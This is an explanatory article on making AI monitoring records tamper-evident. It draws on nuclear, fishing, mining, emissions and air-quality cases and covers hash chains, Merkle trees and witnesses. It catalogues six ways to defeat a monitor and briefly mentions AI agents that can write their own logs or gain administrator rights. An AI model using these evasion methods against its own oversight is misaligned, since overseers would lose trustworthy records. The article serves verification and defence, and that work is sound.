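# Tamper-proof audit records for AI monitoring systems: who can disable a monitor, and how its records can withstand the party being monitored

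## What does an AI monitor record, and who gains if the record fails?

An AI monitoring system observes and records an activity, and sometimes limits it, on behalf of a verifier who is not there to watch, such as a regulator, an auditor, a customer or the other party to a treaty. The verifier relies on the record and often has little other evidence. The monitored party is whoever the monitor constrains. In many arrangements it also owns the building, pays for the electricity and employs the administrators, so a company that wants to train a model it has promised not to train can often get access to the machine that would record the training.

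### Two kinds of monitoring system

People use "AI monitor" both for a system that watches an AI and for an AI that watches something else. The records differ.

Monitors can sit at different distances from the AI they watch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places a device at the edge of the data centre, on every wire that carries information between the machines and the outside world. The device stores a short fingerprint of each message, and the verifier can later demand the original message and check that it matches. The design is for sites with 100,000 or more AI chips. It is still a specification, and the researchers expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) places taps closer to the AI, on each chip or each server, to log random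 samples of the data going in and out. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a chip draws, rather than its data, to check what its owner says it is doing.

Other monitors follow AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. These monitors record a step-by-step trace of what each agent did. According to *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), one agent can produce dozens of entries within seconds while hundreds of others run alongside it. The paper therefore applies a set of fixed rules before using an AI auditor, which costs more to run. The rules flag suspicious sequences, such as sensitive data entering an agent's working memory, followed by a transfer out of the system.

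An AI that monitors a facility, a fleet or a supply chain uses data from cameras, door sensors, vehicle trackers and delivery papers. A model turns this data into statements, such as that a truck left the loading bay at ten past two or that the seal on a container is intact. A useful record holds the statement, the sensor reading behind it, the time, and the version of the model that produced it. Without the reading and the version, the verifier has only the model's statement to rely on, which may be wrong even if nobody has interfered.

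The problem of trust is much the same for both, and one example can illustrate most of it. An operator runs a building with 10,000 AI chips and rents them to a deployer, the party that runs an AI system for its own use or for customers. A monitor in the building writes about one million job records a day, or nearly twelve a second. Each record gives the start and end of a job, the chips it used, the account that ordered it, and fingerprints of the program and the data. The verifier is in another city, perhaps another country, and wants to know whether the records describe what the chips did.

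### Logs, hashes and signatures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's systems and networks. The simplest log is a text file to which a program keeps adding lines. Anyone with permission to change the file can alter those lines, so the record is only as trustworthy as the people who have that permission.

The fingerprints are hashes, short strings of fixed length that a hash function computes from data of any length. According to the *hash function* entry in NIST's computer security glossary, nobody can feasibly construct data to fit a hash chosen in advance or find two different pieces of data with the same hash. If the operator changes one digit in a job record, the record's hash changes too, and a verifier who kept the old hash will see the mismatch. This protection depends on the verifier's copy, because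 an operator who holds both the record and the only copy of its hash can alter the record and calculate a new hash to match.

Hashes also help a monitored party protect confidential data, because the verifier can hold a fingerprint of a customer's data without seeing the data itself. But the data cannot be recovered from a hash, so the design by Cankaya and colleagues requires the monitored party to store all the hashed data for as long as the agreement lasts. If the originals disappear, the verifier can prove that data was transmitted but cannot learn what it was.

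A digital signature links a record to its signer. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) says the check reveals unauthorised changes, authenticates the signer, and gives a third party evidence that this signer and no one else produced the signature. The check does not show that the signed statement is true. Anyone who obtains the monitor's private key can also sign altered records that pass every check.

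Once the verifier has the hashes, it need not examine all million records. If a fraction *p* of them is false and the verifier checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks will find at least one with 96 per cent probability, however large the log. In the building with 10,000 chips, an operator would reach that rate by falsifying a thousand records a day.

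The figure is less reassuring than it looks because some records cover far more computing than others. A month of training on half the chips could appear as a single job, and 3,200 random checks out of a million records would include that job only about once in 300 attempts. A verifier should therefore weight the selection by chip-hours, though no weighting can catch a job that was never recorded.

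### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant, tamper-responding

Keeping the private key away from the monitored party is partly a matter of hardware, and much of the vocabulary comes from banking. Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* tells how banks concluded that ordinary operating systems would not protect customers' PINs, particularly from the banks' own staff, and moved the secrets into separate devices. The International Organization for Standardization grades the protection of such devices in ISO's *Banking — Secure cryptographic devices (retail)* (2000):

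- A tamper-evident device shows that someone has attempted an attack. A seal that breaks on opening is the everyday example.
- A tamper-resistant device puts passive physical protection in the attacker's way, such as a hardened case.
- A tamper-responding device (ISO's word is "responsive") detects the attack and acts to stop it from succeeding, typically by erasing its keys.

The same grades appear in ISO's *Financial services* (2024), the current edition of the companion standard. Applying them to AI monitors takes some care, because each grade is based on an assumption about which parties are on the same side.

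Tamper evidence is useful only if someone checks it. *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011) describes the aim as an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. ISO likewise relies on someone noticing that a device is damaged or has gone missing for a while. In a bank, that person works for the bank and wants to know, but the people who walk past an AI monitor in the operator's building every day work for the operator, so the verifier learns nothing from a broken seal until an inspector visits.

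ISO calls an attack "not feasible" when it would cost more than it brings in, and NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) likewise aims to make any attack cost more than its possible payoff. A manufacturer can estimate what a stolen set of card PINs is worth. It is much harder to put an upper limit on what a concealed training run is worth to a company or a government, so a tamper-resistant device good enough for a cash machine may be far too weak for an AI monitor. The NIST standard also makes the operator responsible for ensuring that the protection is sufficient, which is reasonable for a federal agency guarding its own data but would put the party being monitored in charge of protecting the monitor against itself.

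Erasing a monitor's keys in response to tampering keeps them secret, but the monitor can then no longer sign records, which may be what the monitored party wanted. The ISO standard does not cover denial of service. A dead device also doesn't prove guilt, because the operator will have innocent explanations to offer, and some of them will be true. For example, some security modules erase themselves when they get too cold, and aircraft holds can fall to −40 °C. Anderson reports in *Tamper Resistance* that modules his group bought online arrived dead.

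The standard has three grades, and "tamper-proof" is not one of them. Engineers who build such devices regard the word as "merely an aspiration", as Smith puts it, and ISO states that absolute security is "not practically achievable". Marketing departments use the word anyway, and *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, repeats a vendor's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access". Enclaves are areas of a processor that the machine's own administrator should not be able to read or change.

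Such descriptions have proved wrong before. In *Tamper Resistance: a Cautionary Note*, Anderson and Kuhn found vulnerabilities in a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available. Anderson's later chapter, *Tamper Resistance*, is more favorable and probably fairer to good equipment. He judges that many devices on the market are insecure but that the best modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack. His own group spent years on one of these modules, the IBM 4758, and never broke the hardware, although they found that the banking software most customers ran on it could leak keys. We can therefore say of some devices that nobody has yet broken them in a given way, but this doesn't prove that they are tamper-proof, that their software is secure, or that the data they receive is accurate.

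### Three adversaries

The facility operator controls the power, network and doors. If it opens a cabinet, nobody outside learns of it unless the monitor sends a message over the operator's own network. If the record fails, the operator could use its chips for a training run it has agreed not to conduct or for a customer it is not allowed to serve.

The supply chain manager decides what workers install, what the trucks carry and what the papers declare, and so can act before the monitor has recorded anything. If 10,400 chips arrive and the papers declare 10,000, the monitor may work perfectly for years without recording the other 400. The gain may come from hidden capacity, from diverting chips to a forbidden buyer, or from selling a cheaper part as the real one. Security agencies have long treated transport as a risk. NIST's definition of *protective technologies* covers tamper-evident materials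 that detect or deter the substitution of cryptographic equipment throughout its life, including during shipping.

The deployer may never see the hardware, but it controls what the system logs, which accounts the entries are logged under, and how long they are kept. It gains most from a failed record after something has gone wrong, when the log becomes evidence against it. If the deployer keeps records for thirty days and a complaint arrives on the fortieth, the evidence is gone without any tampering. Records can also fail because accounts are shared. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites survey figures in which 45.6 per cent of organisations run AI agents on shared access keys. Their logs can show which key acted but not which agent used it. Carelessness presumably explains most of this, but a deployer with something to hide benefits in the same way.

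An AI agent that can write to its own logs is another case, and a practical one. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists session logs among the resources that the language model can access directly in a popular class of open-source agents.

One company can fill all three roles, as an AI developer with its own data centres and purchasing department does. When the roles are separate, their interests may conflict, which helps the verifier. The operator in the example bills the deployer for chip time, so a deployer that wants to conceal a thousand chip-hours must also account for an invoice that lists them. This no longer helps the verifier if the operator and deployer agree to share the gain from concealing them.

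### Six ways to defeat a monitor

The monitored party can switch the monitor off, so that no records exist for a period. It can feed the monitor false inputs, so that the monitor accurately records false information; Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road, are an example from outside AI. It can move work out of the monitor's reach, while the monitor keeps recording everything within it. It can change or delete entries afterwards. It can replace the monitor with a lookalike device or program that reports what the monitored party prefers. Or it can show different records to different readers, such as one history to the regulator and another to the customer, each internally consistent.

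The table sets these against the powers of each adversary.

| | Facility operator | Supply chain manager | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | Cuts power or network | Delivers a unit that fails | Disables logging |
| Feed it false inputs | Controls what sensors and cables carry | Declares false contents or origins | Mislabels jobs |
| Keep events from it | Runs work on unmonitored machines | Leaves chips off the inventory | Uses accounts the monitor does not cover |
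| Rewrite its record | Has access to the storage | Amends shipping and stock records | Deletes entries or shortens retention |
| Replace it | Swaps the unit on site | Swaps the unit before delivery | Substitutes its own logging software |
| Show different records | Controls the connection to each reader | Gives buyer and regulator different papers | Exports different extracts |

Every cell has an entry, but some of the attacks are harder than others. An operator needs skill to replace a well-built unit without leaving a trace, but almost none to unplug it, and a deployer can often turn off logging by changing a setting. Hashes and signatures help mainly against rewriting records, and against showing different records to different readers if those readers compare what they received. Physical protection helps mainly against replacing the unit.

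The older standards cover a different range of attacks. ISO (2016) lists five attack scenarios for a banking device: penetration, monitoring, manipulation, modification and substitution. In each, an attacker does something to the device or learns something from it, which makes sense for a device that guards a secret. An operator that runs a job on 400 undeclared chips does nothing to the monitor, so the log stays intact and every signature is valid. Otsuka and colleagues observe that records are only as trustworthy as the environments that generate them, and here the operator controls the environment.

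## How have monitored parties defeated their monitors?

The best-documented cases come from nuclear inspection, fishing, coal mining, car emissions and air quality, fields that have relied on monitors for much longer than AI has. In the five cases below, the monitored party mostly turned the monitor off or changed what reached it. None of the cases depended on breaking a hash or forging a signature.

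### Iran's cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, installed cameras and meters in Iranian plants under a 2015 agreement that limited the country's nuclear programme. The devices belonged to the IAEA, but Iran could decide whether they stayed. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), when Iran stopped carrying out the agreement in February 2021, it and the IAEA temporarily arranged for the equipment to keep running and the recordings to stay in Iran under seal. Inspectors could view the recordings if Iran returned to the agreement.

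In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj, Iran, damaged the IAEA's equipment there, and Iran removed four cameras. When inspectors examined the cameras in September, the data storage from one was missing from the debris, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. The inspectors could not tell whether the data from the other three was recoverable. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the IAEA could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

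On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that all monitoring equipment beyond its basic safeguards obligations would be removed, including 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. Around 40 cameras covered by a separate safeguards agreement would stay, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. On 9 June inspectors took down the first cameras and stored them on site, with their recordings, under IAEA seals.

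The simplest of the six ways to defeat a monitor is to switch it off, and Iran used a letter to have the IAEA's monitoring equipment switched off. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the Agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. Iran did not restore the equipment in that time. Three years later, the Agency concluded in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it could never restore its knowledge of Iran's production of centrifuges, centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

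At best, the sealed recordings can show what happened before the cameras came down, and some may no longer exist. The IAEA had stored recordings at the Tehran Research Centre and at workshops in Isfahan. Its 2025 report lists a building at the research centre and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan among the places that air strikes hit that June.

Those strikes by other states also began a larger loss of monitoring. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the United States joined the attacks, and the IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its inspectors for safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025), but Iran cancelled the agreed inspection procedures that month, and new US and Israeli attacks in February 2026 halted inspections again.

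The last known figures, from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), show that Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the other 8 kg is an estimate. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The article also reports Grossi's warning that the stockpile could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but they can't show what the vehicles carried.

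By November 2026, seventeen months after the attacks, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed facilities. They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attack. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June and September 2026, but they had no access to any nuclear facility in the reporting period between those visits, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

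The two sides disagree about the reason, but the gap in the record is the same whichever side is right. Iran says talks on inspections cannot go ahead while the US president threatens further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026).

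### Why a gap cannot be repaired later

The IAEA lost what inspectors call "continuity of knowledge". Bean, Blair and Pickett, in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, describe it as the result of information that is uninterrupted, authentic and sufficient to conclude that nobody is diverting nuclear material. Confidence is highest just after a measurement, then falls because someone may have moved the item or a device may have failed. The next check raises it again. If confidence falls too far, inspectors must do a full re-verification.

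Bean and colleagues write the confidence that one monitoring method provides as a product:

*C* = *C*(initial knowledge) × *C*(time) × *C*(surveillance) × *C*(authentication) × …

Each factor lies between 0 and 100 per cent, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. A camera that signs its pictures perfectly contributes nothing while it is in a sealed box. Using several methods together works better because the overall confidence is then a weighted average, so a door seal still adds some confidence when the camera fails. The researchers note that IAEA practice is stricter than their formula, because where the IAEA relies on two devices jointly, it treats the failure of either as a loss of continuity.

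They also suggest checking at least twice in the time a violation would take. If diverting a quantity of reactor fuel would take twelve months, inspectors should check at least every six months. By the same rule, a verifier worried about a forbidden eight-week training run would need to check at least every four weeks.

Measuring what is there now is enough for some purposes. If Iran presents its enriched uranium, inspectors can weigh it and compare the result with the 440.9 kg they expected, although bombing may have buried or destroyed some of it. They can also count the centrifuges Iran chooses to show them, but they have no expected total to compare with, because nobody outside Iran knows how many it has made since February 2021. This is presumably why the IAEA calls the loss of knowledge about uranium urgent but the loss about centrifuges permanent. In a statement that Crisis Group quotes,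 Grossi told the IAEA's board that any new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would become less certain as the gap lengthened.

Computing resembles the centrifuges more than the uranium. If the monitor in the building with 10,000 AI chips is off for three weeks, the chips can do about five million chip-hours of work in that time. When the inspectors return, they can find all 10,000 chips in place, but a chip that trained a forbidden model looks much like one that stood idle. The finished model fits on a few disks, which may have left the building. Inspectors could use electricity bills to put a limit on how much computing took place, but would learn little from them about its purpose.

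### Ships that go silent

Many fishing vessels carry an automatic identification system (AIS) transmitter, which broadcasts their identity and position. Ships used AIS to avoid collisions before anyone used it to watch for illegal fishing. The crew can turn the transmitter off.

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched 3.7 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019 for gaps. A gap can mean that the crew turned off the transmitter or just that no satellite picked up the signal, so the researchers wrote rules to select the gaps most likely to be deliberate. They considered only waters more than 50 nautical miles from shore and mapped only areas with good reception, where satellites receive more than ten positions a day.

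They found 55,368 suspected cases of disabling, involving more than 40 per cent of the fishing vessels in those waters. The abstract's figure for hidden activity, over 4.9 million hours or up to 6 per cent of the total, is the top of a range because it counts every gap in full, including those that lasted for months. Capping each gap at two weeks lowers the figure to about 2.4 million hours, or 3.2 per cent.

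The rules cannot determine a captain's intent, so the researchers also looked at where ships stopped transmitting. Disabling was more common where refrigerated cargo ships loitered, which suggests that some crews were hiding transfers of fish at sea. It also peaked around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing waters end. The *Oyang 77* stopped transmitting nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and Argentina charged it with fishing there illegally.

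Other gaps in AIS records had innocent explanations, so a verifier who treated every gap as proof of guilt would have accused innocent crews. Tuna boats near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea were probably hiding from pirates. Off Alaska, US trawlers turned off AIS, probably to keep competitors away from good fishing grounds, while the authorities continued to track them through a separate government system.

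The surviving record shows where a ship disappeared and where it came back, and occasionally what it did in between. One crew turned off the ship's transmitter but left another running on its fishing gear. That signal revealed a meeting with a cargo ship, and the vessel's flag state confirmed that a transfer had taken place. Global Fishing Watch, which tracks fishing by satellite, quotes Welch as saying that data on disabling now arrive in real time, so authorities can use them to choose which ships to inspect.

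### A bypassed monitor and two sets of books

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investigators later found several ways the mine had avoided scrutiny, including one involving a methane monitor.

US rules require a methane monitor on machines that cut coal. It must cut the power when methane reaches 2 per cent or when the monitor itself is not working properly. The mine lost production when a monitor failed, and because it owned and maintained the monitors, its own electricians were responsible for clearing the fault. In 2012 a former superintendent pleaded guilty to conspiracy and admitted, among other things, having a machine rewired to run without a working monitor. The rewiring took place in February 2010 on a different machine from the one where the explosion began, so it did not cause the disaster, but investigators might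 never have heard of it if the disaster had not happened.

The superintendent also admitted that staff warned the miners underground when inspectors were on their way. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator, found that the company kept two sets of books. Managers recorded some hazards in an internal production and maintenance book but left them out of the official one that inspectors read. Because both books survived, investigators could compare them and see which hazards the company had known about and not reported, but they could not recover the methane readings that the bypassed monitor never took.

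### Accurate records of false inputs

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without tampering with the measuring equipment. Regulators approved its diesel cars using a standard laboratory test. Software in the cars recognised the test and turned the emission controls fully on, then turned them down on the road. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected and that they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen later put the worldwide total at about 11 million cars.

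A second measurement, taken in a different place, exposed the deception. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the legal limit, and one emitted 15 to 35 times the allowed amount. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, more than a year after the road results appeared.

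The laboratory results were authentic measurements of real exhaust, taken with working instruments, so a more careful audit of the test records would have found nothing. Regulators could test the cars again because the cars and their software still existed. An AI operator that knows which jobs an auditor will examine can prepare for them in the same way, but it need not leave the evidence in customers' hands, as the carmaker did with 11 million cars.

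A Chinese case shows that taking control of a monitor away from the monitored party may not prevent tampering. Guiding Case No. 104 of China's Supreme People's Court, published in 2018, describes an air-quality station in Xi'an that belonged to the national monitoring network. An outside contractor ran the station and local officials had no right to enter it, but their city's ranking depended on its readings. During a relocation of the station in early 2016, one official secretly kept a key. Over the following weeks, he and others repeatedly entered the station and interfered with the air sampler.

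The station sent its false readings every hour to the national centre, which published them and used them to rank 74 cities. The centre uncovered the interference after noticing in a routine data review that the station's readings were suspiciously low. By then the officials had also deleted surveillance video of their visits. Five people received prison sentences of fifteen to twenty-two months for damaging a computer information system. The court reasoned that the sampler they had interfered with was part of the system, so a false input could damage the system as much as an altered file could.

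The surviving data from Xi'an could show when the readings became implausible, but the true pollution levels were lost. Tampering also occurred in the city of Linfen, where 16 people interfered with six stations about a hundred times in a year and seriously distorted the data on 53 occasions. China's environment ministry announced their conviction in 2018.

### What a perfect log would have exposed

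The table shows how much it would have helped if each of these monitors had written to an ideal log. In such a log, nobody can alter or delete an entry, every signature is genuine and every gap is obvious.

| Case | How the monitored party defeated the monitor | What a perfect log would have exposed | What would have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Switched it off | When each camera stopped, and any change to the stored recordings | What the workshops made afterwards |
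| Fishing vessels | Switched it off | Whether the transmitter was off or the satellite missed it | Where the ship went, and why |
| Upper Big Branch | Switched it off; showed different records | The bypass, if the monitor logged its own condition; the second set of books, if both fed the same log | Methane levels during the bypass |
| Volkswagen | Fed it false inputs | Nothing | Emissions on the road |
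| Xi'an | Fed it false inputs; deleted video | The deletion | The quality of the air |

A numbered record kept on board by each transmitter would have helped most with the fishing fleet. Welch and colleagues had only the messages that arrived, so they had to infer intent from maps and reception quality. With the onboard record, an inspector in port could have checked whether a transmitter kept sending while no messages arrived. In Iran, such a record would have added little, since everyone knew when the cameras came down. It might have shown whether anyone had altered the Karaj recordings, but it could not have recovered the missing ones.

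In the Volkswagen and Xi'an sampler cases, a tamper-proof log would have preserved false information under valid signatures. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when someone removes material and leaves the accounts unchanged. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the only way to detect this kind of concealment is to measure the containers and compare the results with the accounts. Similarly, if a deployer labels a forbidden training run as customer service, the AI monitor's log will hold that false label, correctly signed and dated.

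The log still helps against lies. A monitored party that cannot revise its earlier statements is easier to catch once a separate measurement contradicts them, and it cannot claim afterwards that it said something else. But cryptography cannot provide that separate measurement.

### The cases nobody found

All five cases are public because something gave them away or the monitored party acted openly, so they are a poor guide to how often each method is used. If 100 operators switched their monitors off, another 100 fed theirs false inputs, and outsiders discovered 90 of the first group but only 5 of the second, switching off would appear eighteen times as common in the published record, even though both methods were used equally often.

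Detection rates are unknown, but false inputs seem harder to find. Volkswagen sold its cars for about six years before regulators exposed them, and regulators might have taken longer if a university team had tested other models. The officials in Xi'an lowered the readings enough to look odd, and smaller changes might have gone unnoticed.

Even the fishing data, which cover thousands of vessels, have this bias. Welch and colleagues cite an estimate that vessels with AIS carry out 50 to 80 per cent of fishing more than 100 nautical miles from shore. The other vessels never broadcast, so the data cannot show them turning AIS off. The study's national comparisons are also biased, as the researchers acknowledge, because a fleet that uses AIS more has more opportunities to turn it off. Spanish vessels hid up to 14 per cent of their activity, the highest share among the four main flags, but a fleet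 without transmitters would have been recorded as hiding none.

None of the five cases involves a monitored party that replaced the monitor with a lookalike. Few may have tried, since unplugging a device or bribing an electrician is much cheaper. A good replacement would also keep sending normal records, so this method would be the least likely of the six to end up in a court file.

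## Can a log be built that its keeper cannot secretly rewrite?

A monitored party's lies are easier to catch if it cannot revise its log afterwards, but often the monitored party also keeps the log. For example, an operator with 10,000 chips may store the job records on its own disks. Cryptography can't stop the operator from changing those records, but it can let an outsider who holds as little as 32 bytes detect later changes.

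### Chaining the entries

A verifier who kept a separate hash of every job record would collect a million hashes a day, or 32 megabytes. A hash chain replaces them with a single value. Each new hash covers the new entry together with the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

The first entry uses a fixed starting value. Since each hash depends on the one before, the latest hash depends on every entry so far. If someone changes entry 400,000, the hash at that position and all later hashes change.

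Like a single hash, the chain cannot stop an operator that holds the only copy from rewriting the log. The operator can change entry 400,000, recompute the 600,001 hashes from there to the end of the day, and store a chain with no visible flaw. The recomputation takes an ordinary processor about a second.

The operator gets caught only if someone else has a copy of an earlier hash. Suppose the verifier received hash number 700,000 shortly before 5 p.m. The rewritten chain has a different value at that position, and the operator can't construct other entries that lead to the old value, because it would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

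A hash handed over in this way is a commitment, which lets the verifier check later that the entries it covers have not changed. The operator can still secretly rewrite anything logged since the last commitment, which is up to about 42,000 records if it commits hourly and about 700 if it commits every minute.

### Erasing old keys

Frequent commitments need a reliable connection. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a log designed for machines, such as electronic wallets, that are often offline and that an attacker might take over between contacts with a trusted machine.

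Their logging machine starts with a secret key, which the trusted machine also knows. For each entry, it uses the key to compute a tag over the current value of the hash chain. Only someone with the key can produce a valid tag. The machine then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

*A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ)

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over after entry 600,000 finds the key for the next entry but can't work out any earlier one. The intruder can therefore delete old entries but can't forge replacements. At the next contact, the trusted machine derives every key from the first, checks the tags and detects the missing entries.

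Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, call this property forward security. Changing the key once per period instead of after every entry saves work but weakens the protection. An intruder who breaks in partway through a period gets the key for that whole period and can forge entries back to its start, as Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues point out in *CUSTOS*. They also cite reports in which 72 per cent of incident responders had come across tampered logs.

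Schneier and Kelsey state that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover, because from then on the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. An operator that administers the machine from its first day has that control from the first entry. The operator can copy the starting key before the machine erases it, and later produce any history it likes with valid tags. Kelsey wrote in an email, which Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that the method works only if the machine is "honest when the logs are written".

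Shared keys also cause a problem when the two sides distrust each other, because anyone who can check the tags can also forge them. An accused operator can then claim that the verifier made up the evidence. Digital signatures avoid this because the verifier needs only the public key.

Forward security still helps against an attacker who gains control after logging has begun. An AI agent that gains administrator rights halfway through a task is like Schneier and Kelsey's intruder. If the operator set up the log honestly, the agent can't forge the entries that show how it gained those rights.

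### From a chain to a tree

If the operator is dishonest from the start, the verifier has to go back to holding commitments. Confirming that a record belongs to a hash chain then takes a lot of data, because the verifier needs every entry between the record and the commitment, or at least each entry's hash. For a random record, this averages half a million hashes, or 16 megabytes, in a day's log and nearly six gigabytes in a year's log.

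*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes a log keeper that nobody trusts at any time, and replaces the chain with a Merkle tree. Here is a tree for a log with eight entries. Each number stands for the hash of an entry, and each letter is the hash of the two values below it.

```
                 R
           /           \
         E               F
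       /   \           /   \
      A     B         C     D
     / \   / \       / \   / \
    1   2 3   4     5   6 7   8
```

The value at the top, R, is the root. The operator signs it and hands it over as the commitment to all eight entries.

Suppose the verifier holds R and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The operator sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes 4, A and F. The verifier hashes entry 3 and combines the result with 4 to get B, then combines A with B to get E, and E with F to get a root. If this root equals R, entry 3 was in third place when the operator committed to R.

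A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier commitment. Suppose the verifier received a root when the log had six entries. D did not exist yet, so that root was *H*(E, C). (Crosby and Wallach also mark the empty places in the tree, which changes the calculation slightly, but the proof works the same way.) The operator now sends E, C and D. The verifier computes *H*(E, C), which should equal the old root, and *H*(E, *H*(C, D)), which should equal R. If the operator had changed any of the first six entries, E or C would be different, and the operator could not find three hashes that produce both roots.

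Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. If a system logs a million records a day, one day's records fit into a tree with 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a year's records, a proof takes 29 hashes. Crosby and Wallach measured complete proofs of about 3 kilobytes in a log of 80 million events, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

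The tree can also help the verifier find large jobs that random checks tend to miss. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each node stores a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment in a bank log, and the node's hash covers that summary. If each node in the AI building's log stores the largest number of chip-hours used by any job below it, the verifier can ask for every job above 10,000 chip-hours. The operator may leave out any branch with a lower maximum, and the verifier can confirm from the summaries that the list is complete. A job split into many small entries would still escape this search. The same method lets the operator delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

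These protections depend on someone asking for the proofs. An operator that knows nobody will ever check a particular commitment can alter the entries it covers. Crosby and Wallach therefore require that every commitment have some chance of being audited and that at least one auditor be incorruptible.

### Two valid histories

An operator may want to hide a job from the regulator but have to show it to the customer who paid for it. It can do both with a split view, keeping two logs that differ only in that entry and giving each reader the roots and proofs from one of them. Every proof succeeds because each log is consistent with its own earlier versions.

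In a rollback, the operator presents an older copy of the log, with its genuine signature, as the current one, which omits every later entry. A reader who has seen a later root will notice, but a newly appointed auditor may not.

Readers can expose a split view by comparing roots. If the regulator and the customer hold different signed roots for the same log at 500,000 entries, the signatures prove that the operator's key signed two histories, and a court can check this without trusting either reader. The difficulty is making sure that readers compare their roots.

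The operator can publish the log's roots where everyone will see them. Crosby and Wallach mention newspapers, where a root would take up only 64 characters. With a daily paper, the operator could still change entries added since the last issue.

Readers can also pass roots to each other. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the parties whose events enter the log must forward each root they receive to auditors immediately, so that they cannot later help the keeper rewrite the log. Only one honest auditor has to check each root. This works well when a log has many readers with different interests. But a data centre's log may have only a regulator and a few customers as readers, and a customer who is hiding something with the operator will not forward anything.

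Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed for a log. When the operator sends a new root with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof and countersigns the root if the proof is valid. Readers then reject any root without enough countersignatures. If they also require recent countersignatures, the operator cannot pass off an old log as the current one. The witness never sees the records, which makes the arrangement easier for an operator with trade secrets to accept, but also means the witness can't tell whether the records are true.

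The protection depends on how many countersignatures readers require. If they require *q* of *n* witnesses to sign, any two groups of *q* share at least 2*q* − *n* members. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of ten, an operator would need at least five witnesses to sign both histories to maintain two. With a requirement of seven, it could show one history to seven witnesses and another to seven others, even if every witness were honest. It could also maintain two histories this way if the regulator and the customers relied on different witnesses.

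In an earlier version of this idea, from Schneier and Kelsey's paper, logging machines record each other's current hashes in their own logs, so rewriting one log later would contradict the others. Witnesses now exist for software and web logs. Transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, describes 15 dedicated witness devices that custodians keep. IPng Networks, the Swiss network operator that published *Certificate Transparency*, runs witnesses as a courtesy to other developers. Some witness services are only for testing, and Google's team warns on Transparency.dev that nobody should rely on its development witnesses for any purpose.

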